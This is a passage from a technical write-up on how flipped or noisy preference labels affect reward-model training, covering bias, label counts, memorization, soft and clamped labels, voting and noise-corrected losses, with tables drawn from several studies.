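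They also give conditions under which agreement with noisy labels implies agreement with the true order. Their main assumption is that labelers are right at least half the time and more often when the margin is larger. Uniform flips satisfy it, since the chance of a correct label rises from 50% at a tie to 1 − ε at a very large margin. They then prove a minimum for how often the reward model ranks pairs correctly.

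The guaranteed minimum is too low to be reassuring when labels are noisy. Let D be the share of noisy labels that disagree with the reward model's ranking. Even with the most favorable choice of the bound's free quantities, the guaranteed share of correctly ranked pairs is at most 1 − 4√D. This is better than chance only if D is below 1.6%. With a uniform flip rate of 10%, even a perfect reward model disagrees with at least 10% of labels. The bound is then below zero, so the theorem guarantees nothing, although the model may still rank pairs correctly.

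The example with A, B, C and D also shows that a reward model can agree with the labels as often as possible and still rank a pair wrongly. The reward model ranks all three compared pairs correctly, so no other scores could agree with more of the labels. Its only mistake is on A and B, a pair with no labels. A test set of any size would miss this mistake if it were drawn from the same three kinds of pairs.

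### Flips that fall on near ties

Concentrated flips mainly affect the margins of the pairs they fall on. Suppose three responses have true rewards of 2.0, 1.8 and 0, and all three pairs are equally common. If the labeler chooses at random between the two nearly tied responses and is otherwise unaffected, a sixth of all labels are flips. The table compares this with uniform flips at the same average rate, and with a labeler that makes no flips but adds half a point to the second response because it is longer.

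| Labels | First response | Second response | Third response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flips | 2.00 | 1.80 | 0 |
| Coin toss on the near tie | 1.91 | 1.88 | 0 |
| Uniform flips, one label in six | 1.14 | 1.02 | 0 |
| Half a point extra for the second response | 2.00 | 2.30 | 0 |

Labeling the near tie by coin toss reduces the learned gap between the best two responses from 0.20 to 0.04, but both remain about 1.9 points above the worst. The first response still scores higher than the second because it wins more often against the third. Losing most of the gap does little harm, since choosing the second response instead of the first lowers true reward by only 0.2 points. Uniform flips shrink all the gaps by around 40%.

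Errors that become steadily rarer as the margin grows may cause no distortion. For example, labels from the second simulated labeler of Gao, Alon and Metzler follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with every true reward divided by the noise setting γ. The margin between responses A and C therefore equals the margin between A and B plus the margin between B and C. With unlimited labels, the learned order is right whichever pairs the labeler compares, provided that the comparisons connect all the responses.

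*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* tested this kind of noise by drawing labels at random from the Bradley-Terry model, and 33.6% of the 300,000 labels differed from a noiseless labeler's choice. The relationship between optimization and reward kept the same form as with clean labels, although the fit was slightly looser. The paper's theory also predicts the same form, but only with more comparisons, which the paper suggests are needed for the noise to average out. A uniform flip rate of 10% makes far fewer labels wrong but leaves a bias that no amount of data removes. The share of wrong labels is therefore not enough to predict the bias without some idea of where the errors fall.

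The learned margins also depend on which pairs are flipped. The labeler described earlier decides 18% of pairs by position, with the order randomized. If those pairs are mostly near ties, the result resembles the second row of the table. But if position decides 18% of pairs at every margin, for reasons unrelated to the responses, the reward model cannot distinguish those pairs from the rest, so it learns the same margins as it would from uniform flips at a rate of 9%, with a ceiling of 2.31.

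Flips can also be more common on some topics than others. If 30% of labels on mathematics prompts are flipped but only 5% on casual conversation, the ceilings are 0.85 and 2.94. The reward model will then show much smaller differences between good and bad mathematics than between good and bad conversation, even if the true differences are equal.

Unlimited data can reveal how often labels of a certain kind point each way, but not which individual labels are flips. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) calculated how well anyone could identify a flip from a single label, given the true scores and even odds that the label was flipped. The best possible guess is wrong 27% of the time at a margin of 1 and 12% of the time at a margin of 2, because ordinary variation can also make an unflipped label disagree with the true scores.

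### Errors that the labeler repeats

The last row of the table shows why more data doesn't remove systematic error. The labeler chooses as if the second response were worth 2.3, and its labels fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly with that value. The labels would be the same whether the extra half point came from quality or from length, so collecting more of them only increases the statistical confidence that the second response is the best.

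Random flips don't cancel this kind of error either. In the table's last row, the learned margin between the best two is 0.3 in the wrong direction. If 25% of the labels were also flipped at random, the labels on that pair alone would imply a margin of about 0.15, still in the wrong direction. Uniform flips weaken true preferences and systematic errors alike, so removing the flips would strengthen both.

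Real preference data contain such patterns. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) studies a reward model trained on Skywork-Reward-Preference, a public dataset of comparisons, and describes it as exploiting surface cues that do predict the preferred response in that dataset, so relying on them reduces the training loss. The paper proposes estimating how each training pair affects performance on a separate benchmark, RM-Bench, and retraining with some pairs weighted more heavily than others. The benchmark supplies information that the original labels lack and that more labels from the same source would not add.

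Some contradictions look random but have a lasting effect. In Constitutional AI, the reward model's input omits the principle that the software drew for each comparison. Siththaranjan and colleagues call such unseen influences hidden context. Suppose that 60% of draws lead the labeler to rank three responses A, B, C, and the other 40% lead it to rank them B, C, A. The labels then favor A over both B and C 60% of the time, and B over C every time. The average win rates are 60% for A, 70% for B and 20% for C.

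If all pairs are equally common, the reward model scores B at 1.55, A at 1.24 and C at 0, so it ranks B above A even though most labels on that pair favor A. If the dataset contained only comparisons between A and B, A would score 0.41 higher than B. A builder who treats the 40% of labels that favor B as noise that averages out would expect A to score higher in both cases. Whether A or B *should* score higher depends on how the builder meant to combine the principles, and that can't be determined from labels that don't record the principle.

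## Working out how many labels make up for the flips

Flips cause bias and also make chance errors matter more in a finite dataset, because they weaken the preference in the labels while the random variation stays about the same. A builder can calculate how many extra labels would offset the larger effect of chance at a given flip rate, but those labels would not remove the bias.

### What a noisy label is worth

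Suppose responses A and B are nearly tied, with a true margin of 0.2 in B's favor, so 55% of unflipped labels favor B. That is 5 points more than an even split. Uniform flips multiply this lead by 1 − 2ε, so a flip rate of 25% cuts it to 2.5 points. Each label is still close to a coin toss, so the random error in the observed share hardly changes. That error falls with the square root of the number of labels, so detecting a lead half as large takes four times as many. In general, near a tie,

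labels needed with flips / labels needed without flips = 1 / (1 − 2ε)²

At a flip rate of ε, each label keeps (1 − 2ε)² of its information, so 100,000 labels with a flip rate of 10% carry about as much information as 64,000 without flips. Making up for the flips takes 1.6 times as many labels at a flip rate of 10%, 4 times as many at 25% and 25 times as many at 40%. Without flips, the majority of about 270 labels on this pair would favor B 95% of the time. The same reliability takes about 420 labels at a flip rate of 10%, 1,090 at 25% and 6,800 at 40%.

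Labels on clear-cut pairs lose more. Statisticians measure how precisely a label determines the margin by its Fisher information, which is the squared slope of the label's probability divided by the label's variance. For an unflipped label, this equals p(1 − p), where p is the probability that it favors B. Dividing that by the Fisher information of a noisy label gives the factor for any pair:

factor = q(1 − q) / ((1 − 2ε)² p(1 − p)), where q = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

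| Unflipped labels that favor B | Factor at ε = 10% | Factor at ε = 25% | Factor at ε = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 4 | 25 |
| 73% | 1.7 | 4.8 | 32 |
| 95% | 4.0 | 17 | 127 |
| 99% | 15 | 77 | 607 |

Unflipped labels on a clear-cut pair nearly all agree, and the frequency of the rare exceptions indicates how large the margin is. Flips add many more exceptions, which make the real ones hard to distinguish. Flips also increase the number of labels needed to tell which response is better, but that number stays small. If a single unflipped label identifies the better response 95% of the time, matching that accuracy with a flip rate of 25% takes the majority of 13 labels.

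These factors assume that the builder can't tell which labels are unreliable. The labeler described earlier decides 18% of pairs by position, which makes 9% of its labels wrong. If that happens equally often at every margin and the software shows each pair once, a label on a near tie keeps 0.82², or 67%, of its information. Showing every pair in both orders exposes the 18%, so the builder can drop them and keep the other 82% with their full information. But this takes two calls per pair, so each call yields 41% of the information in a clean label. If new pairs are easy to get, labeling more of them once each gives more information for the same number of calls.

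Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, found the same dependence on the flip rate ε through a different analysis. They studied DPO and related methods on data whose positive and negative examples form separate clusters in the network's internal representation. Up to logarithmic terms, the number of examples their guarantee requires grows as 1/(1 − 2ε)², and it is higher when the clusters are more diffuse. In their tests on statements about an AI's wishes, accuracy held up to higher flip rates for a behavior whose positive and negative examples lay far apart than for one whose examples lay close together. The separation also depends on the model. It was largest in an instruction-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters and smallest in a base model with 3 billion, and models with greater separation were more robust to flips.

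### Why networks can learn through random flips

Training data rarely includes many labels for the same pair, so the averaging has to happen across similar pairs. Suppose 100 pairs each contain a polite response and a rude one, and every unflipped label favors the polite response. Suppose also that 25 labels are flipped, and that the flips have nothing in common that the network could learn instead. While the model still scores both responses equally, a flipped label moves the margin between them as far as an unflipped one, but in the opposite direction. The 75 unflipped labels raise the score for politeness and the 25 flipped ones lower it, so the net push toward politeness is half as strong as it would be without flips.

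In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues added 100 randomly labeled images of handwritten digits for every correctly labeled one, and a convolutional network trained on the mix still classified more than 90% of clean test images correctly. Because the random labels mostly canceled out, the noise had much the same effect as using fewer examples per training step. Larger batches and an adjusted learning rate partly compensated for this effect.

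We can check the formula against their results. If there are α random labels for every correct one, the preference for the right answer shrinks by a factor of 1 + α, so the total number of labels needed should grow as (1 + α)² and the number of correct labels among them as 1 + α. Going from 10 to 50 random labels per correct one should take 4.6 times as many correct labels. Rolnick and colleagues needed about 2,000 correct labels in the first case and 10,000 in the second to reach 90% accuracy, which is 5 times as many.

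The 100-to-1 result is less encouraging for preference data, because a preference label has only one wrong value. With ten digits, the wrong labels spread over nine alternatives, so the correct digit is still the most common label even though 89% of labels are wrong. The same ratio of random to clean preference labels would give a flip rate of 49.5%, and for nearly tied responses it would take about 10,000 times as many labels to compensate.

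For two outcomes, the theoretical limit is a flip rate of 50%. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proved that below this limit, some kinds of network trained on enough data reach the best possible accuracy without any correction for noise. The theorem is about choosing the more likely label, so it doesn't guarantee accurate margins. It also requires symmetric noise. Rolnick and colleagues tested noise that favored particular wrong digits, and accuracy held up as long as the correct digit remained slightly more common than any other label. A systematic error breaks that condition, because most labels on the affected pairs are wrong.

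### When networks memorize the flips

Networks can also fit labels that follow no pattern. Suppose again that all unflipped labels favor the polite response, that 10% of labels are flips, and that the margin has reached its ceiling of 2.20. At this margin, the Bradley-Terry loss makes each correct label push the margin up with a force of 0.1 and each flipped label push it down with a force of 0.9. Nine correct labels balance one flip, so changing the score for politeness can't reduce the loss. The network can reduce it only by using details such as an unusual name in the prompt to treat the flipped pairs differently. This memorization makes the scores worse on new responses that share those details.

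The training loss gives a simple warning. If 10% of labels are uniform flips, no reward model that judges only by the responses can have an average loss below

−0.9 log 0.9 − 0.1 log 0.1 = 0.33

At a flip rate of 25%, the minimum loss is 0.56. A training loss well below the minimum shows that the network has fitted individual labels. The minimum is lower when the flips are concentrated in some of the pairs. It is 0.14 if a fifth of pairs have coin-toss labels and the rest have no flips. The builder therefore needs to know roughly how the flips are distributed.

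Repeated passes over the data (epochs) make memorization more likely. In the first epoch, the network trains on each flip for the first time and mostly learns patterns that many pairs share. Later, the correctly labeled pairs produce little loss, and much of the remaining loss comes from the flips. Im and Li note that earlier theoretical work on classification proved that stopping training early can protect against noisy labels. They limit their own guarantee to training that stops while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value, because developers usually fine-tune language models for a limited number of steps to avoid overfitting.

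Stopping early does not help with kinds of response pair that appear only once or twice, because no other labels outweigh a flip. Even a large dataset can have few labels on rare topics. If labels would always agree without flips and each has a 10% chance of being flipped, a kind of pair that appears once has a 10% chance of teaching the wrong preference. The majority label is wrong 2.8% of the time with three examples and 0.9% of the time with five.

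Larger networks tolerated more noise in the digit experiments, even though they can memorize more. Reward models show no consistent effect of size. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) reversed 30% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences. A reward model built on the 350-million-parameter OPT kept 89% of its best accuracy, while one built on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 kept 79%. The chat version of the same Llama model kept 93%, but its developers had already trained it on part of HH-RLHF.

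### Tests on reward models

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, trained ordinary Bradley-Terry models on clean and noisy datasets of two sizes, which allows a direct test of whether more labels can make up for flips. These models were a baseline for their own method. They drew 40,000 or 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, a large mixed collection of preferences, and reversed 25% of the labels in the noisy versions. They trained for two epochs, starting from two of Google's small language models. The table gives accuracy in percent on held-out Unified-Feedback pairs and on RewardBench.

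| Training labels | Gemma 2B, held-out | Gemma 2B, RewardBench | Gemma 2 2B, held-out | Gemma 2 2B, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000, original | 68.8 | 64.5 | 74.5 | 75.7 |
| 40,000, 25% reversed | 66.0 | 61.1 | 71.2 | 67.5 |
| 400,000, original | 72.1 | 68.2 | 76.6 | 77.5 |
| 400,000, 25% reversed | 69.5 | 67.3 | 74.5 | 76.4 |

In all four columns, 400,000 noisy labels did at least as well as 40,000 original ones. If accuracy rises by the same amount each time the dataset doubles, matching the 40,000 original labels would take between 3.5 and 10 times as many noisy ones, depending on the column. The formula predicts a factor of 4 for near ties and 17 for pairs with a 95% preference, so the results are roughly consistent with the formula but too noisy to test it more closely. But on a smaller test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the Gemma 2 model scored 82.4% when trained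 on 40,000 noisy labels and 81.9% when trained on 400,000, compared with 84.2% when trained on 40,000 original labels.

The original labels in Unified-Feedback presumably contain flips too, but this doesn't change the prediction for near ties. Two independent sources of flips multiply a small lead by (1 − 2ε₁)(1 − 2ε₂), so reversing another 25% of labels halves the remaining lead. Clear-cut pairs should need fewer labels than the formula gives, because the existing flips have already made their labels less one-sided.

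The human ratings in HelpSteer2 record which response is better and by how much, on a seven-level scale. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used these ratings to train the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 as a reward model that predicts the level. To add noise, they replaced a share of the labels with random draws from the seven levels. Three of the levels favor the right response, three favor the wrong one and one is a tie, so the flip rate is much lower than the share of labels replaced.

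| Labels replaced | Labels now favoring the wrong response | Labels now a tie | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 11% | 4% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 21% | 7% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 32% | 11% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 43% | 14% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

(The columns on wrong labels and ties cover only pairs whose original label was not a tie.) Afsharrad and colleagues describe the result at 25% replacement as competitive with the clean baseline, and the drop of 3.9 points on RewardBench is close to what chance could produce. When they instead moved labels up or down by one level, which never reverses a preference, RewardBench scores varied between 80.8% and 84.6%, and the best score came when every label had been moved. The decline from 50% replacement onward is too large and too regular to be chance.

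Scores on individual categories are less reliable than the averages. On the reasoning part of RewardBench, the model trained with half its labels random scored 61.9%, while the one trained with all its labels random scored 66.8%. The second model had learned nothing about quality, so its score must come from a preference that happens to suit those test pairs.

In the same study, after five epochs on 8,677 pairs with the original labels, the reward model predicted the exact level for 60% of training pairs but only 30% of test pairs, so it had partly fitted individual labels. When all the labels were random, however, its performance on the training pairs barely improved, which means five epochs were not enough for this model to memorize them.

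Shen and colleagues ran a broader test, with four datasets and four starting models. At 30% reversed labels, the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy on held-out pairs. Shen and colleagues conclude that accuracy is largely unaffected until 30 to 40% of labels are reversed. These percentages make the models look more robust than they are, because random guessing gets half the pairs right. If the best accuracy is 70%, guessing achieves 71% of it. A model that keeps 79% is then 55% accurate, so it has lost about three quarters of its advantage over chance.

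More labels from the same dataset may not help on other kinds of test, either. Shen and colleagues found that larger training sets usually improved accuracy on held-out pairs but often left RewardBench scores unchanged or lowered them. Training on 10,000 pairs from SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, gave better results on that benchmark than training on 140,000 from HH-RLHF. A builder who has to compensate for flips may therefore gain more from labeling new kinds of response than more of the same.

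### Why accuracy falls slowly and what it misses

Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher. Uniform flips shrink a margin without reversing it, so a pair is misranked only if the chance error exceeds the shrunken margin. If chance errors are normally distributed and stay the same size, the probability of ranking a pair correctly changes as follows.

| Without flips | ε = 10% | ε = 25% | ε = 40% |
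|---|---|---|---|
| 99.997% | 99.9% | 97.7% | 79% |
| 97.7% | 95% | 84% | 66% |
| 84% | 79% | 69% | 58% |

Scores on a benchmark of mostly easy pairs will barely change at low flip rates, then fall steeply as the rate approaches 50%. The average score can hide large losses on close pairs, which are the ones that matter when a policy's responses are all fairly good.

Random label errors move accuracy toward 50%, so they can raise it when it starts below 50%. Some test pairs in RewardBench have a rejected response that looks better on the surface. Duan and colleagues' Gemma 2B baseline scored 37.3% on these pairs with the original labels and 43.9% with a quarter of the labels reversed. The reversed labels most likely weakened a preference that was leading the model to the wrong answer, and they taught it nothing useful about such pairs.

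Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, measured several things that accuracy misses. Wu trained reward models on 160,800 pairs from HH-RLHF for one epoch, reversing between 0 and 50% of the labels, and repeated each run with several random seeds. With 10% of labels reversed, DeBERTa, a network with 86 million parameters, lost only 0.9 points of accuracy but ranked 11% of test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels. Some of those changes corrected errors and others introduced them, so their effects on accuracy nearly canceled out. Part of the 11% may be ordinary variation between training runs.

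As the flip rate rose, margins shrank much faster than accuracy fell. DeBERTa's average margin halved at a flip rate of 16%, while its accuracy stayed above 61% up to a rate of 30%. Gemma 2 2B's average margin halved at 33%. With unlimited labels, uniform flips would halve a very small margin at a rate of 25% and larger margins at lower rates. That effect alone can explain DeBERTa's 16% but not Gemma's 33%. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, halving every score has the same effect as doubling the penalty's coefficient, β, so two reward models with the same accuracy can train quite different policies.

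Wu also found that DeBERTa's scores became more dependent on length. The correlation between a response's length and its score was 0.16 with the original labels, 0.22 with 10% reversed and 0.29 with 30% reversed. This may be because every pair provides evidence about length, so the network can still learn a preference for longer responses from very noisy labels. Far fewer pairs provide evidence about a subtle factual error, and flips can hide that evidence completely. If so, random flips in a limited dataset shrink the reward model's preferences overall and also shift it toward features that are common and easy to detect, which a policy can exploit.

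In one experiment, Wu reversed every label in a chosen group of pairs, which made the errors systematic. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly eliminated the average margin, while reversing the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. This need not contradict the earlier result that flips on near ties do little harm, because a labeler that chooses at random on close pairs reverses only half of their labels and gives the network no wrong pattern to learn.

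### How much noise each study tested

"30% noise" can mean that 30% of labels were flipped, or that the researchers replaced 30% with random ones, about half of which are still right. A builder comparing an estimated flip rate with published results needs the share of labels that ended up flipped. In all but one of the studies below, the researchers chose which labels to change without regard to the responses, so the figures apply best to uniform flips. The exception is *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, where the flips fall mainly on near ties.

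| Study | How the noise arose | Labels reversed | Effect on the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu | Reversed a fixed share of labels | 10% | DeBERTa's accuracy fell by 0.9 points, and 11% of test pairs changed order |
| Afsharrad and colleagues | Replaced 25% of labels with random levels | About 11%, plus 4% ties | RewardBench accuracy fell from 84.3% to 80.4% |
| Afsharrad and colleagues | Replaced 50% of labels with random levels | About 21%, plus 7% ties | RewardBench accuracy fell from 84.3% to 75.7% |
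| Duan and colleagues | Reversed a fixed share of labels | 25% | Held-out accuracy fell by 2 to 3 points, and ten times as many labels roughly made up for it |
| Shen and colleagues | Reversed each label with a fixed probability | 30% | Reward models kept 79 to 95% of their best held-out accuracy |
| *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* | Drew labels from the Bradley-Terry model | 33.6%, mainly near ties | The relationship between optimization and reward kept its form, with a slightly looser fit |

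## Choosing the label format and the training loss

A builder can store a verdict as a single choice, a probability or the result of several votes, and can train with a loss that either ignores flips or accounts for them. Some of these options reduce random errors and others reduce the bias that flips cause, so the best choice depends on which is the bigger problem.

### Hard and soft labels

A hard label records only which response won. If a labeler gives response B a probability of 0.6 on one pair and 0.99 on another, both pairs get the same hard label. Soft labels keep the difference, because the loss is smallest at a margin of 0.41 on the first pair and 4.6 on the second.

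Bai and colleagues got much better results from soft labels than from hard ones when the labeler answered directly, without writing out its reasoning. They suspect this is because the labeler was fairly well calibrated. A labeler is calibrated if the responses it gives a 70% probability of being better are in fact better about 70% of the time.

Bai and colleagues took these probabilities from a pretrained model not yet trained as an assistant, and other labelers may be worse calibrated. An overconfident labeler that gives a probability of 95% on pairs where it is right 73% of the time would teach a margin of 2.94 instead of 1. A builder can check for this by having people judge a few hundred pairs, grouping the pairs by the labeler's probability, and comparing each group's probability with how often people agree with the labeler.

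Soft labels also help with position effects. Lee and colleagues ask the labeler about every pair in both orders and average the two probabilities. If the labeler gives B a probability of 0.9 when B comes first and 0.1 when it comes second, the average is 0.5, which moves the reward model's scores for the two responses closer together. A hard label from one randomly chosen order would have the same effect on average, but it would add random error to every such pair.

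### Clamped labels

Reasoning before answering makes the labeler's probabilities less informative. The reasoning usually names the better option, so the labeler then gives that option a probability near 1, even when the choice was close. Bai and colleagues dealt with this by clamping, which moves any probability outside a chosen range to the nearest end of the range. Without clamping, the policies learned to give more extreme responses. Clamping to 20–80% slightly improved the results, and 40–60% improved them further, so they used that range for their main experiments. They judged these improvements qualitatively from the policies' responses, without scores.

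Clamping caps the margin the reward model can learn at 1.39 for the wider range and 0.41 for the narrower one. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, a margin of 1.39 multiplies the odds between two responses by about a million, and a margin of 0.41 by only 58. The smaller multiplier alone could explain the less extreme responses.

A larger β would also have restrained the policy, but on every prompt. The reward model in this experiment also learned from 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, which presumably had hard labels. Clamping the 182,831 AI labels therefore reduced the weight of harmlessness relative to helpfulness, which may explain part of the improvement.

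### Why clamping can help when flips do harm

A confident label for B that has been clamped to 0.6 contributes this loss, where m is B's margin over A:

−0.6 log σ(m) − 0.4 log σ(−m)

If the builder instead keeps the hard labels and reverses 40% of them at random, 60% of labels contribute −log σ(m) and 40% contribute −log σ(−m), so the average loss is the same. With unlimited data, the two datasets produce the same reward model, with the same cap on its margins. More generally, label smoothing, which replaces hard labels with 1 − α and α, has the same effect on average as uniform flips at rate α.

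In a finite dataset, randomly flipping labels is very different from clamping them, because the flips add variance. While the reward model still scores both responses equally, each clamped label contributes a gradient of magnitude 0.1 that raises the margin. A hard label contributes a gradient of magnitude 0.5, which raises the margin if the label is correct and lowers it if the label is flipped. Over 100 similar pairs, the net gradient averages 10 in both cases, but with flips it has a standard deviation of 4.9. Over five pairs, flips outnumber correct labels 32% of the time and lower the margin, while five clamped labels always raise it.

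Clamping also removes the benefit of memorizing labels. Without clamping, a network can bring its loss close to zero by memorizing which labels are flipped. Clamping raises the minimum loss on every pair to 0.67, and the network can reach that minimum by giving all pairs the same margin, so learning details that distinguish individual pairs doesn't lower the loss further.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, 2024) saw a similar benefit from soft labels on human preference data. They trained a reward model on the 10% of HH-RLHF pairs with the strongest preferences. The training loss quickly fell to zero while the loss on held-out pairs rose. They attribute this to the model learning surface patterns. Soft labels kept the training loss above zero and improved the model's performance.

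Clamping does not correct labels that the labeler itself flipped. If 10% of its confident labels are wrong, clamping weakens the right and wrong labels by the same factor, so the wrong ones have as much influence relative to the right ones as before.

### Asking the labeler more than once

Labeling a pair three times and keeping the majority label removes some of the flips that vary from call to call. If each label has an independent 25% chance of being flipped, the majority is wrong when at least two of the three are flipped, which happens 15.6% of the time.

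The three calls used for a majority vote on one pair could instead label three new pairs. Near a tie, a label with a flip rate of 25% carries a quarter of the information in a clean label, so three new pairs provide as much information as 0.75 clean labels, while the majority vote provides as much as 0.47. New pairs also provide more information when the preference is clear, but the advantage is smaller. Asking a third time only if the first two labels disagree reduces the average to 2.4 calls per pair, but labeling 2.4 new pairs would still provide more information.

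A majority vote reduces the bias. At a flip rate of 25%, a true margin of 1 shrinks to 0.47 with single labels but only to 0.66 with the majority of three labels. This benefit depends on keeping only the majority verdict. If the builder stores a two-to-one split as a soft label of 0.67, the expected loss is the same as for three separate labels, and the learned margin stays at 0.47. Voting therefore makes most sense when new pairs are hard to get, or when the dataset is already so large that bias matters more than random error.

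Voting also requires the labeler to be right more often than wrong on each kind of pair. If the labeler chooses at random, the majority of three labels is no more accurate than a single label. If it picks the worse response in 60% of runs, the majority of three picks that response 65% of the time, and the majority of a hundred does so nearly always. More repeats make the vote more likely to match the labeler's most frequent choice, so they can turn a partly random error into a systematic one.

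Lee and colleagues tested repeated labeling on their summarization pairs. For each pair, they sampled several chains of reasoning from the labeler at a temperature above zero and averaged the resulting preference probabilities.

| Answers per pair | Temperature | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 78.0% |
| 16 | 0.3 | 76.2% |
| 16 | 0.5 | 75.1% |
| 16 | 0.7 | 74.0% |
| 16 | 1.0 | 72.8% |

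Lee and colleagues asked about each pair in both orders, so 16 answers took 32 calls. At a temperature of 1.0, those 32 calls produced worse labels than two calls at zero. Averaging four answers gave results within 0.4 points of averaging 16, so more answers would not have helped. Lee and colleagues suggest that randomness lowers the quality of the reasoning. In one of their examples, the labeler's reasoning at temperature 1.0 credited a summary with naming the parasite some kittens had caught, although only the other summary named it.

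By contrast, Bai and colleagues saw a small gain in accuracy from averaging five lines of reasoning. The two results may be compatible, because averaging can do better than one randomly sampled answer and still do worse than one answer generated at temperature zero. Lee and colleagues did not compare averaging with one randomly sampled answer.

Varying the principle from label to label averages out more than run-to-run variation. Bai and colleagues found that drawing a principle at random for each label made the reward model's scores notably more robust than using the same principle for every label, and it required no extra model calls.

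### Correcting the loss for a known flip rate

If the builder knows the flip rate, the loss itself can cancel the bias. Natarajan and colleagues proposed such a correction for classification in 2013, and Chowdhury and colleagues applied it to DPO. The aim is a corrected loss that, averaged over the flips, equals the ordinary loss on the unflipped label. Let L(A) and L(B) be the ordinary losses for labels that favor A and B, and let C(A) and C(B) be the corrected ones. An unflipped label for B is recorded as B with probability 1 − ε and as A with probability ε, and the reverse holds for A, so

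(1 − ε)C(B) + εC(A) = L(B)

εC(B) + (1 − ε)C(A) = L(A)

Multiplying the first equation by 1 − ε and the second by ε, then subtracting, eliminates C(A) and gives

C(B) = ((1 − ε)L(B) − εL(A)) / (1 − 2ε)

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, prove a more general version that allows different flip rates in the two directions.

In the wifi example, B's margin is 1, so L(B) is 0.31 and L(A) is 1.31. At a flip rate of 25%, the corrected losses are −0.19 for a label that favors B and 1.81 for a label that favors A. If the unflipped label favors B, the corrected loss averages 0.75 × (−0.19) + 0.25 × 1.81 = 0.31, which equals the ordinary loss L(B).

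The negative number reflects a practical problem. On a single pair, the corrected loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so a network that memorizes individual labels can reduce its loss without limit. This happens because the two ordinary losses differ by exactly the margin, which makes the corrected loss equal to the ordinary loss minus ε/(1 − 2ε) times the margin in the label's direction. The subtracted term adds a constant push toward each label, 0.5 at a flip rate of 25%. Over many similar pairs, the flipped labels counteract this push, and the average loss has a minimum.

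The correction also makes each label's effect more variable. Under the ordinary loss, a label for A and a label for B produce gradients with respect to the reward difference that are 1 apart. Under the corrected loss, they are 1/(1 − 2ε) apart, where ε is the flip rate. This gap is 2 at a flip rate of 25% and 5 at 40%. For a single kind of pair, offsetting the added variance takes as many labels as making up for the information lost to flips, so the correction removes the bias but doesn't reduce the number of labels needed.

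Correcting for label noise with a wrong estimate of the flip rate ε can be worse than not correcting at all. The table shows what the reward model learns from unlimited labels when the true flip rate is 10%.

| Flip rate the builder assumes | Learned margin if the true margin is 1 | Learned margin if the true margin is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (no correction) | 0.78 | 1.83 |
| 5% | 0.87 | 2.22 |
| 10% | 1.00 | 3.00 |
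| 15% | 1.18 | No limit |
| 20% | 1.44 | No limit |

At a true margin of 3, 86% of the recorded labels favor the better response. A flip rate of 15% would allow at most 85%, so if a builder assumes that rate, the loss keeps falling no matter how large the model's margin gets. Errors of this size are easy to make because labels that disagree on 18% of pairs are compatible with flip rates from 10% to 18%. Assuming too low a rate is safer because it only leaves part of the bias in place.

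Correcting for a single flip rate also fails when the rate differs between topics. Suppose the rate is again 30% on mathematics and 5% on conversation, and the true margin is 1 in both. Without correction, the margins would be 0.37 in mathematics and 0.89 in conversation. Correcting for the average rate of 17.5% changes them to 0.58 and 1.52, which widens the gap between the topics.

### Three ways to allow for flips

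Another way to correct for flips is to include them in the predicted probability. The reward model predicts that the recorded label favors B with probability ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(m), and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the recorded label. With unlimited data and the right flip rate, this loss gives the same margins as the unbiased loss, and it is never negative.

*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares how strongly each loss pushes the model toward a label. The table shows the results of the paper's formulas at ε = 25% for labels to which the model assigns a high, near-50% or low probability.

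| Loss | Model gives the label 95% | 50% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Label smoothing | −0.20 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Unbiased | 0.55 | 1.00 | 1.45 |
| Flips included in the prediction | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

The unbiased loss has its largest gradient on the labels to which the model assigns the lowest probability, which include most of the flips it could detect. Including flips in the prediction reduces the gradient on those labels to nearly zero. This protects the model from flips once it has learned the general pattern, but also makes it slow to correct its own confident mistakes. Label smoothing lowers the margin on labels to which the model already assigns a very high probability, because their margin has passed the cap.

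Luo and colleagues tested the first three losses with DPO. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on 19,852 pairs from UltraFeedback, with up to 30% of the labels reversed at random. They gave the two adjusted losses the true reversal rate. A separate reward model compared each policy's responses with those of a policy trained by ordinary DPO on the original labels. A win rate of 50% means the two policies did equally well.

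| Loss | 10% reversed | 20% reversed | 30% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Label smoothing | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| Unbiased | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |

The unbiased loss undid most of the damage at a 10% flip rate but only about a third of it at 30%, which is consistent with the variance it adds growing with the flip rate. Label smoothing increased the damage at every rate, probably because it shrinks margins that the flips have already shrunk. Builders who smooth labels to prevent overconfidence in a reward model should therefore not expect smoothing to correct for random flips as well.

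### Estimating a flip rate for each pair

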